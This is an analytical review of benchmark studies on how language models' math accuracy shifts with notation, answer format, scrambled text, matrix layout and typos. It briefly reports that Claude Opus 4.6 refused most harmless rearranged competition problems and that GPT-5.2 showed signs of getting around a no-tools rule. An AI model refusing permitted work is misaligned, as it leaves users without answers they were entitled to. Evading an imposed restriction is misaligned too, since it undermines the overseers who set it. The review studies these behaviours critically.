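One of the paper's examples is a triangle with an area of ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. Its three forms could look like this:

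| Form | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | A right triangle has legs of 5 and 12. Find its area. | ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 |
| Coordinate | A triangle has corners A(1, 2), B(6, 2) and C(1, 14). Find its area. | B is 5 units to the right of A and C is 12 units above it, so ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 |
| Vector | The corners A, B and C have position vectors i + 2j, 6i + 2j and i + 14j. Find the triangle's area. | The arrow from A to B is 5i and the arrow from A to C is 12j. Their cross product has length 60, and half of that is 30 |

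Here i and j are arrows of length 1, with i pointing right and j pointing up. The cross product of two arrows is a third arrow, whose length equals the area of the parallelogram that the first two span. The triangle is half of that parallelogram.

All three versions have the same content and answer, so they are equivalent variants. But the Euclidean version helps the solver more by stating that there is a right angle and giving the two lengths, which a solver of the other versions has to work out.

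The conference abstract mentions ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but the full results cover eleven, including proprietary models of unknown size. These are the percentages of problems they solved:

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.6 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 66.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.9 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6 | 55.7 | 44.9 | 39.2 |
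| GPT-5.2 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 44.9 | 43.7 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.6 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B (110 problems) | 30.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 13.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |

Every model did better in Euclidean form than in vector form. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the paper gives 14). Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with coordinates than with vectors.

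### Robust and fragile successes

The last column is the all-variants-correct score, which the researchers call Invariance@3. It splits the score in any one form into two parts. For the Euclidean form, let A be the share of problems that a model solves, R the share that it solves in all three forms, and F the share that it solves in Euclidean form but fails in at least one other form. Every Euclidean success falls into exactly one of the last two groups, so

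A = R + F

R is the robust part of the score and F is the fragile part. The same equation holds for coordinates and vectors, with the same R but a different A and F. Since F can't be negative, R can't exceed A in any form:

R ≤ the lowest of the three accuracies

A model that solves 46.5% of the problems in vector form can therefore solve at most 46.5% of them in all the forms, however well it does with the other notations. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has results for 157 problems, comes fairly close to this limit.

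| Form | Solved | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 94 | 63 | 31 |
| Coordinate | 82 | 63 | 19 |
| Vector | 73 | 63 | 10 |

Of the problems the model solved in Euclidean form, it failed a third in at least one other form. It failed 11 of these 31 problems only in vector form, 6 only in coordinate form, and 14 in both. A benchmark that used only vector form would report a lower score, but of the problems the model solved in that form, it also solved 86% in both of the others.

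The successes overlap far more than they would by chance. If success in one form were unrelated to success in the others, the model would have solved only about 23 problems in all three. Some of the 31 fragile successes may also come from randomness.

Randomness alone doesn't explain why the failures lean towards vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25 problems in Euclidean form but not in vector form, and 4 the other way round. McNemar's test gives

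z = (25 − 4) / √(25 + 4) = 3.9

The mid-p value is about 0.00006, so vectors were almost certainly harder for this model under the conditions of the test. The same comparison was significant at the 5% level for six of the eleven models.

The researchers ran 33 such tests, one per model for each pair of forms. Thirteen were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, three remain significant: Euclidean against vector form for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Euclidean against coordinate form for Qwen2.5-7B.

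### Vector solutions take more steps

GeoRepEval attributes the gaps solely to the choice of representation. It suggests that models rely on methods tied to particular notations instead of abstract geometric reasoning, but says its results don't prove this. However, a new notation can also change how much work a problem takes.

GeoRepEval counts one operation for finding the area of a right triangle in Euclidean form. The full vector method takes 19: six subtractions to find the two vectors, six multiplications and three subtractions for their cross product, and three squares and a square root for its length. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time would solve the Euclidean version 99% of the time and the vector version only 83% of the time. This 16-point gap is larger than any in GeoRepEval, and it assumes that the model understands both versions perfectly.

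The actual difference in work is usually smaller. Many of the 19 operations involve zeros, and a solver who notices the right angle can simply compute ½ × 5 × 12. The researchers list longer solutions as one of four possible explanations, along with denser symbols, less exposure to vectors in training, and algebraic errors.

They tried to adjust for difficulty with a regression that included the prompt's length and symbol density, and the form of the problem still mattered for eight of the eleven models. But the regression didn't account for the length of the solution, which is the concern here. Counting the steps in a worked solution or giving the same problems to students would better measure difficulty.

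Students are sensitive to presentation too, according to research cited by Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*. They took algebra story problems from a 1981 study and rewrote each one as an equation and as a sentence about an unknown number. In one story, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3 miles per hour, and is away for six hours. The task is to find how far he went. The equation is

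x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

and the answer is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles. A model that receives the equation doesn't have to set it up, which may be the hardest part of the story problem.

Nath and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call the models' sensitivity to form substantial in their abstract, but describe the gaps in average accuracy as modest in the caption of their main chart.

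### Convert the problem, then solve it

GeoRepEval also tested a two-step procedure on six models. The model first rewrote each coordinate or vector problem in Euclidean form, then solved it in a second pass. The table shows the percentage of problems solved directly and the percentage solved with this procedure.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 → 94 | 52 → 96 | 46 → 96 |
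| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 95 | 56 → 96 | 45 → 97 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45 → 91 | 44 → 90 | 35 → 88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 → 87 | 78 → 89 | 72 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 → 77 | 21 → 83 | 23 → 78 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21 → 23 | 14 → 13 | 13 → 16 |

The paper highlights the 52-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash on vector problems. It takes such gains as confirmation that capable models could already solve the problems and had failed because of the notation.

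The Euclidean column makes this hard to accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 34 points on problems already in Euclidean form, which needed no conversion. Something else about the procedure must have raised those scores, and it probably raised the vector scores as well. That leaves only about 15 points of the model's 50-point gain on vectors that conversion could explain. Even those 15 points are uncertain, because scores near 100% have little room to differ.

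The paper also reports that conversion didn't help weak models. This is true of LLaMA-3.1-8B but not of Qwen2.5-7B, which the appendix puts in the same lowest group and which gained 55 points on vectors, more than any other model.

A fairer control would have a model restate every problem in its original notation and then solve it in a second pass, with the same answer format and marking. If the vector scores rose as much as they did with conversion, conversion would not be the cause of the gain.

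### Signs of a problem with the marking

The two sets of scores may not be comparable. The researchers also report how often a model gave identical answers in all three forms. If an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer character for character, three correct answers must also match one another, so a model can't be right in all three forms more often than it gives identical answers.

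Five of the six models break this rule in the two-step results. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in all three forms on 91.8% of the problems but gave identical answers on only 74.1%. The marking must have accepted the same value written in different ways, such as sqrt(8) and 2*sqrt(2). The abstract of *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* describes "strict answer matching". If the researchers marked the direct answers more strictly than the two-step answers, the change in marking alone would have raised the scores in every form.

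GPT-5.2's direct results also look odd. It scored far below GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from the same company, on textbook problems. It gave identical answers in all three forms on about 129 of the 158 problems, but only 73 of those answers were marked correct. On the other 56 or so, it apparently gave the same answer three times and was marked wrong each time. A slip in a cross product would rarely produce the same number in three notations. The pattern could easily arise if the marking rejected the form of a correct answer, the reference answer was wrong, or the model misread the problem the same way each time.

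Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash later scored about 95% on the same problems, so few of the reference answers can be wrong. The answer format, the marking and the single pass are therefore more likely causes of the low direct scores.

### Answers in JSON

The direct prompt required a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. The reply had to contain only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the final answer. According to the prompt, breaking any rule would make the answer wrong, and one rule forbade ordinary line breaks inside the reasoning.

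A demanding JSON template can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 of the hardest MATH problems. The model solved 88.7% when it could write freely and 52.5% when it had to fill in a long template with many fields. Most of the loss came from the length limit, which cut off 49% of the replies. Quadrupling the limit raised accuracy to 84.0%. In a related experiment, letting the model reason freely before putting the result into JSON raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%. Separating reasoning from formatting can thus improve accuracy substantially without any change of notation.

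But GeoRepEval's template is short. When Fan used a similarly light one, Claude Haiku 4.5 did no worse than in free text (90.3% against 86.0%). *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also found no loss for this model, which scored 91.8% on MATH-500 in free text and about a point more in JSON. JSON alone is therefore unlikely to explain the model's 60% on school geometry, though a tight length limit or the strict extra rules could have lowered that score.

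The open-weight models in Lee and colleagues' test lost between 1 and 12 points on MATH-500 when prompted for JSON. A second pass that only reformatted a finished answer recovered most of the lost points. These losses are too small to explain Qwen2.5-7B's 45-point gain on Euclidean problems.

Marking can make such losses look larger than they are. Lee and colleagues first compared answers with a program, which rejected correct ones such as "10%" where the reference was 10. After they switched to a language model as the judge, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

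JSON may also affect the three notations differently. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to put LaTeX inside JSON. LaTeX commands start with a backslash, which has a special meaning in JSON, and only 47.4% of the replies were valid. Accuracy on MATH was 8.5%. When a new prompt asked for plain notation such as a/b and sqrt(n) in the answer field, accuracy rose to 39.0%. GeoRepEval already required plain notation for the final answer, but it allowed symbols and equations in the reasoning. Models often write arrows and cross products in LaTeX, so vector solutions may have broken the JSON format more often than Euclidean ones, which would explain part of the gap between the two forms.

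Counting format errors separately from wrong answers would help settle this. Nath and colleagues did this, and in a version of their test where models could reply only with Python code, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were violations of the reply rules.

### TREAT and theorems in disguise

In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave models theorems rewritten as unfamiliar but equivalent formulas and asked them to name each theorem rather than solve a problem. This skill matters because a mathematician or a proof-writing program can use a known result only after recognising that it applies.

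The theorems come from English Wikipedia. Mazdarani and Toxtli kept 737 whose content they could express as a formula, and GPT-5 Pro wrote 29,480 variants of them. One way of disguising an inequality is to introduce an extra number:

a ≤ b is equivalent to: there is a number s ≥ 0 such that b = a + s

Take the triangle inequality for ordinary numbers, |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|. In the new form, for all x and y there is a number s ≥ 0 such that |x| + |y| = |x + y| + s. In a form that is harder to recognize, for all x and y the minimum of (|x| + |y| − |x + y| − s)² over all s ≥ 0 is zero. Both are equivalent to the original, but neither looks much like an inequality between sums.

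Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each variant was equivalent to its original, and the researchers discarded those that failed. They also used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For the first disguise, Z3 looks for numbers that satisfy a ≤ b but not the new condition, or the reverse. If no such numbers exist, the general pattern is valid. This doesn't show that GPT-5 Pro applied the pattern correctly to every theorem. Z3 also can't decide some kinds of variant, and this is often true of those built from an intermediate step of a proof, which make up 415 of the 960 test items.

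The researchers also read 100 variants themselves and found no errors. If those 100 had been a random sample, the true error rate could still plausibly be up to about 3%. The uncertainty here is larger because the variants came from only ten theorems.

Logical equivalence doesn't determine which theorem a formula should be named after, because any two statements that are always true under the same assumptions are logically equivalent. The simple patterns avoid this problem because they work for any a and b, whether or not the inequality holds. A formula from the middle of a proof may have more than one defensible name, but TREAT accepts only one theorem and its recognised aliases.

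### Scores on 960 disguised theorems

For the main test, Mazdarani and Toxtli chose 160 theorems that all six models had said they knew, with six variants of each. A model could name a theorem or reply that it couldn't identify one. The figures are percentages of the 960 items.

| Model | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Malformed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.7 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
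| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8 | 9.2 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 17.8 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0 | 6.0 | 47.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.9 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.1 | 2.3 | 86.6 | 0.0 |

The first three columns add up to 100%, so they already include the malformed replies. "Wrong name" also includes related theorems from the right area of mathematics, which the paper counts separately.

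The ranking partly reflects how willing each model was to answer. GPT-OSS 120B named a theorem only 129 times, but it was right in 83% of those cases, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The prompt told models to give no name if they couldn't do so responsibly, and some evidently followed this instruction more strictly than others. But caution doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, named fewer theorems than Gemini 3.1 Pro and still got slightly more right.

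When the researchers accounted for each theorem's six items being related, GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro was no longer significant.

The six models averaged 37.9% accuracy on statements about minimums, the hardest of the large groups, and about 45% on counting formulas and formulas from proofs. These groups may contain different theorems, so the difference in accuracy could come from the theorems as much as from the notation.

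Three models tried again when their first reply was malformed or contained no name, and this recovered many of the failures. Qwen3 Coder's score rose from 46.9% to 74.9%, well above GPT-5.4 Pro's score on one attempt. The retry kept all the right answers from the first round, so scores could not fall. Qwen3 Coder gained 269 right answers after giving 242 malformed replies, so much of its improvement may have come from repairing its output.

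A hint about which area of mathematics a formula came from raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 47.0% to 63.1%. But with the same kind of hint, the model also named a theorem for 329 of 960 altered statements that didn't express any valid theorem. Gemma 3 12B gained 17 points from such hints and made no mistakes of this kind.

### The missing score for the standard form

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that models often fail to recognise a familiar theorem once its notation changes. This conclusion assumes that the models would have recognised the theorem in its usual notation, and the evidence for that is the models' self-reports. Each model received a list of theorem names, reported which ones it knew, and briefly described their content. Nobody marked the descriptions, and Mazdarani and Toxtli acknowledge that this was not a matched test.

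The familiarity check also reversed the task, giving the model a theorem's name and asking for its content, while the main test gave a formula and asked for the name. A model could describe a theorem correctly but fail to name it from its standard formula, perhaps because several theorems look alike or because the prompt makes the model less likely to offer a name.

Without a score for the standard formulas, we cannot calculate a format gap. If GPT-5.4 Pro could name 95% of the theorems from their usual formulas, the disguises would have lowered its score by 34 points. If it could name only 65%, they would have lowered it by about 4. The researchers could measure the gap by giving each model the 160 standard formulas with the same prompt and marking, then comparing the results theorem by theorem.

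## Competition problems in rearranged text: the Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Researchers in Toronto published the Robust Reasoning Benchmark in 2026. It applies 13 reversible text changes to the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Undoing a change restores the original problem, whereas rewriting a geometry problem in vectors keeps the mathematics but can lengthen the solution. The two most robust models lost less than a tenth of their accuracy on average, while some open-weight models lost about half. A model can also fail because it doesn't restore the text, runs out of space or refuses to answer, so a loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect weak mathematics.

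### One sentence, rearranged

The sentence "Take 12 from 30." has the answer 18. Here it is after three of the changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Words in reverse order | 30. from 12 Take |
| Letters reversed within each word | ekaT 21 morf .03 |
| Mixed word by word with "Add 5 to 9." | Take Add 12 5 from to 30. 9. |

The first result looks like an instruction to take 30 from 12, which would give −18. The second turns 12 into 21. In the third, the model must solve only the first of the two problems. The benchmark also mixes two problems letter by letter, which turns these two sentences into a string beginning with "TAadkde".

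Other changes write the text into a grid. In a horizontal grid, the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. In a vertical grid, it runs down the first column and up the second. The example has 16 characters, so it fits a grid of four by four (the dots are spaces):

| Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|
| T a k e | T · f . |
| · 2 1 · | a 2 r 0 |
| f r o m | k 1 o 3 |
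| . 0 3 · | e · m · |

The horizontal grid keeps "Take" and "from" in one piece, but the vertical grid breaks up every word.

For 12 of the 13 changes, the prompt includes the rule in plain English and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it. The remaining change needs no decoding. Golsefid describes the changes as adversarial encodings rather than natural variation, which is fair. Few people will ever type a competition problem in a zigzag pattern, so the scores are mainly useful as a stress test.

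### Falls of 3% to 53%

The researchers tested eight models. These are the average falls in accuracy over all 13 changes for five of them:

| Model | Average fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The drops seem to be relative to each model's score on the plain text, since some open-weight models lost 100% on particular changes. All the models did fairly well when the benchmark only replaced some of the terms in a problem. The open-weight models did worst when it split words into single letters. Qwen3-30B and a DeepSeek model solved none of the problems when the benchmark mixed them letter by letter or wrote them in a zigzag cipher.

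An average over 13 changes can hide a large fall on one of them. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with horizontal grids but only 65% with vertical ones, a difference of about ten problems out of 30. Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%. The researchers suggest that training on text that runs from left to right makes columns hard to follow. Vertical grids may also be harder because they break up words. Language models read text in tokens, short chunks such as a word or part of a word, and a vertical grid leaves almost none of the usual chunks intact.

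### Restoring the text is a second task

The researchers conclude that the reasoning of current models is often overfitted to standard text. But correctly restoring a problem reproduces the standard text, so even a model that depended heavily on familiar wording would have that wording by the time it started on the mathematics.

Suppose a model solves a share s of the problems in plain text and correctly restores a share d of the rearranged ones. If it then solves the restored problems as often as the originals, and never succeeds without restoring them,

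accuracy on rearranged text = d × s

The relative fall is 1 − d for any s, so Qwen3-30B's average fall of 47% could mean that it restored 53% of the problems and was as good at mathematics as before. Testing the models on restoring the text alone would show whether this happened. Reddy and colleagues ran this kind of check for numbers in unfamiliar digits.

Restoring the text might also make the mathematics harder by filling the model's working with clutter. The researchers tested a related idea by giving models several ordinary problems to solve one after another in a single reply. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems. This drop is better evidence of a weakness in long reasoning than the scores on scrambled text, because the models didn't have to decode anything. While the models worked on a later problem, their middle and late layers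 still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention (a measure of how much a model draws on each part of the text) to the earlier ones. These percentages don't prove that the earlier problems caused the mistakes.

The researchers report no results for people. Someone with pencil and paper could presumably copy out a vertical grid slowly but accurately, then solve the problem as usual. Without human results to compare against, it's hard to say how large a drop in a model's score would be surprising.

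Familiarity with the problems may also have helped the strongest models, since both exams were online long before GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. A model that recognises a famous problem after restoring a few phrases can give the remembered answer without restoring the rest.

### Cut-off answers and refusals

The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if it reaches the 32,000-token limit before it is finished. This rule probably affected Nemotron-7B on problems whose text ran around the edge of a rectangle. Its answers to them averaged 27,000 tokens, and none was right. The researchers describe such long answers as unproductive loops, so a higher limit might only have produced longer loops.

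The 32,000-token limit can't explain most of Qwen3-30B's failures on vertical grids. Its answers there averaged 13,000 tokens, so at most about 41% of them can have reached the limit. About 1% of its answers were right, so well over half were wrong despite ending before the limit.

Claude Opus 4.6's fall has a different cause. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions, though they couldn't confirm this from outside. A refusal is a real failure for a user who wants an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. Claude's 52% therefore reflects quite different behaviour from Nemotron-7B's 53%, although the figures are almost identical.

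Scoring only the problems that Claude attempted would only partly solve the problem. If Claude refused the most heavily scrambled prompts, the remaining ones would be easier than average. The comparison with plain text would have to use the same problems and report the refusals separately.

### Matrices as LaTeX, lists and tables

Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, tested a much milder change of layout. Their problems concern matrices, which are grids of numbers, and they wrote each matrix in LaTeX, as a table with vertical bars between the entries, and as a list of rows. One matrix looks like this as a list:

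[[2, −1, 3], [0, 4, −2], [−1, 1, 5]]

A typical task is to find the determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries of a square matrix. For this one, the usual method gives

2 × (4×5 − (−2)×1) + 1 × (0×5 − (−2)×(−1)) + 3 × (0×1 − 4×(−1)) = 44 − 2 + 12 = 54

The same method requires 60 of the small calculations in brackets for a five-by-five matrix, and a single wrong sign makes the result wrong. The models had to work without a calculator or code.

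The researchers compared the layouts on matrices with four and five rows, using nine models and 200 questions per layout for each size. Layout made hardly any difference with four rows. With five rows, its effect on determinants depended on how well the model could calculate them. The second column below comes from the main test of 50 determinants, and the third comes from the 30 determinants in the layout experiment.

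| Model | Solved in the main test | Solved in each layout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 in all three |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 of 50 | 14 in LaTeX, 26 or 27 in the others |
| Mistral Large | 18 of 50 | More in LaTeX than in the others |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 of 50 | 0 or 1 in all three |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 in all three |

GPT-5.2's gap of at least 40 points is too large to dismiss easily. The paper gives no paired counts, but the totals limit the possibilities. If GPT-5.2 scored 26 on tables, the evidence for a difference is weakest if it solved 16 determinants only as tables and 4 only in LaTeX. Even then, McNemar's test gives a mid-p value of about 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5.2 had the most striking result of nine models, and each model answered each question only once. Agarwal and colleagues also mention signs that GPT-5.2 got around the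 ban on tools, which could have affected its scores differently in each layout.

GPT-5.2 did better without LaTeX and Mistral Large did better with it, so neither layout is harder for both models. A benchmark that used only LaTeX would have understated GPT-5.2's accuracy and probably overstated Mistral Large's.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that layout matters only when a model is close to the limit of what it can compute. Their determinant results fit this, but some of their other results don't. With five rows, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63% in LaTeX to between 50% and 54% in the other layouts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 66% to between 59% and 61%. If these are scores on all 200 questions, as they seem to be, GPT-4o answered at least 18 fewer questions correctly in the other layouts. These must have been easier questions, because it already got all the determinants wrong in LaTeX.

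The researchers attribute these losses to misreading in simple tasks, such as multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers, which both models did perfectly with LaTeX input in the main test. Marking could also have played a part, because the benchmark counts correct values in the wrong output format as a failure, and a model that receives a list may reply with one.

### Why gaps are small at both ends

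There is a simple reason to expect the largest format gaps in the middle of the range. The odds of solving a problem are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose an awkward format halves the odds for every model. The effect on accuracy would then depend heavily on where the model started:

| Accuracy in the easier format | Accuracy after halving the odds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
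| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 |

A very strong model has so much to spare that the extra difficulty rarely matters, while a very weak one has almost nothing to lose. (Real formats don't affect every model equally, as GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large show.)

The calculation applies to individual problems, not to a benchmark's average. A model that averages 50% may solve half of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case even an awkward format would barely change its score. The gap is large only if many problems are near the limit of what the model can solve.

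Results from *RePro* (2026), a set of reworded MATH problems whose validity and answers were checked, fit the lower end of the pattern. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, lost 21.1 points on the easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, 12.0 on the second and 10.5 on the third. The losses presumably shrank because it solved fewer of the harder problems to begin with. Some other models did better on the reworded problems than on the originals, often because the new versions stated the conditions more clearly or relied less on a diagram.

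Golsefid changed the layout and punctuation of 100 school problems but kept the words the same. In scores that again give heavier changes more weight, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 98.0% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94.3% to 94.6%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 81.2%. The changes did not lower the two strongest models' scores, but both models already do so well on school problems that the test has little room to show a gap.

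A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't depend on format. When accuracy falls from 98% to 96.1%, errors almost double. On harder problems, the same dependence could produce a gap of 10 or 15 points.

### A strong model answering in JSON

Fan tried to find such gaps by changing the format of the answer instead of the question. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems (5 errors) when it could write freely and 91.0% (12 errors) when it had to fill in a long JSON template. It solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Letting the model reason privately before it replied raised the JSON score to 94.7%.

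According to Fan, format matters most near a model's limit, and the effect disappears when the problems are far too hard. On 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Opus 4.7 solved 28.8% in free text and practically the same share in JSON. But 28.8% is well above zero and, more importantly, 41 problems went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, so the model could either solve or fail many of the problems. If JSON had halved the odds of solving each of these, the split should have been closer to 54 against 27. The even split suggests that JSON did no harm on this test, not that the problems were too hard for harm to show.

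Results for strong models can also change for reasons unrelated to the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% on hard MATH problems with the long template. When Fan repeated the test later, the model scored 60% and 63%, although its scores in the other formats hardly changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company ran the model. If that is right, a model that seems unaffected by a format may not stay that way.

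### Typos that destroy information

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped two neighbouring characters in about 10% of the words in each problem. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell from 96% to 73% with high reasoning effort, and from 97% to 82% with reasoning switched off. These results seem to contradict the idea that strong models cope well with altered text, yet the same model lost only 3% on average in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, where the text looks far more garbled.

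The likely explanation is that some typos can't be undone. Swapping the digits in "Take 12 from 30" gives "Take 21 from 30", a valid problem with the answer 9, so a model given only the altered text can't detect the error. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark also turns 12 into 21 when it reverses each word, but it gives the model the rule for turning it back.

In four smaller models, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a typo hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Damaged words also hurt small models. When Golsefid tested misspellings, checking that the quantities stayed the same, Phi-4-mini dropped from 72.3% to 47.2%, but o4-mini scored 98.9%, slightly above its result on clean text. This is what we would expect if strong models can repair damaged words but no model can recover a lost number.

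Zhu and colleagues argue that extra reasoning makes the damage worse, because GPT-5.4 did worse with high reasoning effort than with none. On GSM8K that difference is nine problems out of 100, and the paper gives no paired counts. A model that reasons carefully about a wrong number will also get a wrong answer. Adding words such as "um", which leaves all the information in place, made almost no difference to the four smaller models.

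### The flagship models of late 2026

The evidence for small gaps in strong models comes mainly from tests of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and older systems. A limited search found no paired comparison of mathematical formats for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a paired test of reworded problems from November, covers eight models, the newest being DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

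DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on the renamed Putnam problems may also fit the pattern, since many of those problems were probably close to its limit. AIME is too easy to reveal similar gaps in the latest flagship models. A useful test would need new problems that these models solve about half the time, with several runs in each format.

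## Solving, choosing and judging: MathCheck and MathArena

In most of the tests so far, a model had to solve a problem and give its answer. Someone who understands a school problem can usually do other things with it too, such as noticing that a number is missing or finding a mistake in another person's working. MathCheck, a test from 2024, measured several of these skills on the same problems, and some models that were good at solving them did badly on the other skills. These results don't clearly show that the models' solving scores were too high.

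### One problem, 24 questions

For *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to build a grid around each of 129 GSM8K problems. The grid crosses four tasks with four versions of the problem. In one of the problems, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. That makes 4 + 5 = 9 points. The tasks look like this:

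| Task | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | How many points did Mike score in total? | 9 |
| Say whether it can be answered | The same story without the number 4 | No |
| Judge a final answer | A solution that ends with 28 points | Incorrect |
| Find the first faulty step | A solution that works out 25% of 4 as 1, but adds 2 in its third step | Step 3 |

Each version of the problem comes with all four tasks. One version only changes the wording. Another adds irrelevant details, such as Mike checking his phone and fixing the tape on his paddle. The last version gives the total and asks for the first score. Mike scores x points and then 25% more than that, or 1.25x, for a total of 9, so x is 4. The faulty solution for this version correctly reaches 2.25x = 9 but then divides wrongly and gets 5.

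The two yes-or-no tasks have two items for each version, so every problem yields 24 items and the whole test has 3,096. Three graduate students checked the material and rejected between 7% and 19% of GPT-4-Turbo's rewritings, depending on the kind of rewriting. Some weak items remain, such as a problem about the cloth needed for a robe that adds a detail about golden thread but ends with an instruction to disregard it.

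### Good solvers that judged badly

Zhou and colleagues tested 26 language models on this grid, and 17 models that can also read images on a similar one for geometry. These are some of the results for the school problems, averaged over the four versions:

| Model | Solve | Can it be answered? | Judge the answer | Find the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| o1-preview | 91.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
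| Phi-3-Medium | 89.7 | 70.8 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.7 | 49.9 | 44.3 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 79.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9 | 65.8 | 77.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 71.1 | 64.2 | 31.9 | 35.1 |

GPT-4o and o1-preview did well on every task. Claude 3 Haiku solved slightly more problems than Llama-3.1-8B but scored 33 points lower on judging answers. All of these models are from 2024 and long out of date.

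The columns don't share a scale. Solving and finding the faulty step are marked by accuracy, but the two yes-or-no tasks use a measure called macro-F1. For each possible verdict,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average over the two verdicts. Suppose a model sees 100 right solutions and 100 wrong ones and calls all of them correct. For "correct" it has 100 hits, 100 false alarms and no misses, so F1 is 0.67. For "incorrect" it has no hits, so F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is 33%, although half of its verdicts were right. Tossing a coin would give about 50%.

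Qwen1.5-72B's 31.9% may mean that it gave nearly the same verdict every time. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored close to random guessing on both yes-or-no tasks. A fall from 80% to 45% therefore looks more like a lack of useful judgment than half the ability.

### Does the grid measure ability better?

Zhou and colleagues tried to check this against two outside measures. One was GSM1k, a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, which models are unlikely to have seen. Scores on the grid correlated more strongly with GSM1k scores than GSM8K scores did. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, for example, did much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, and its low score on the grid would have been a warning of that gap.

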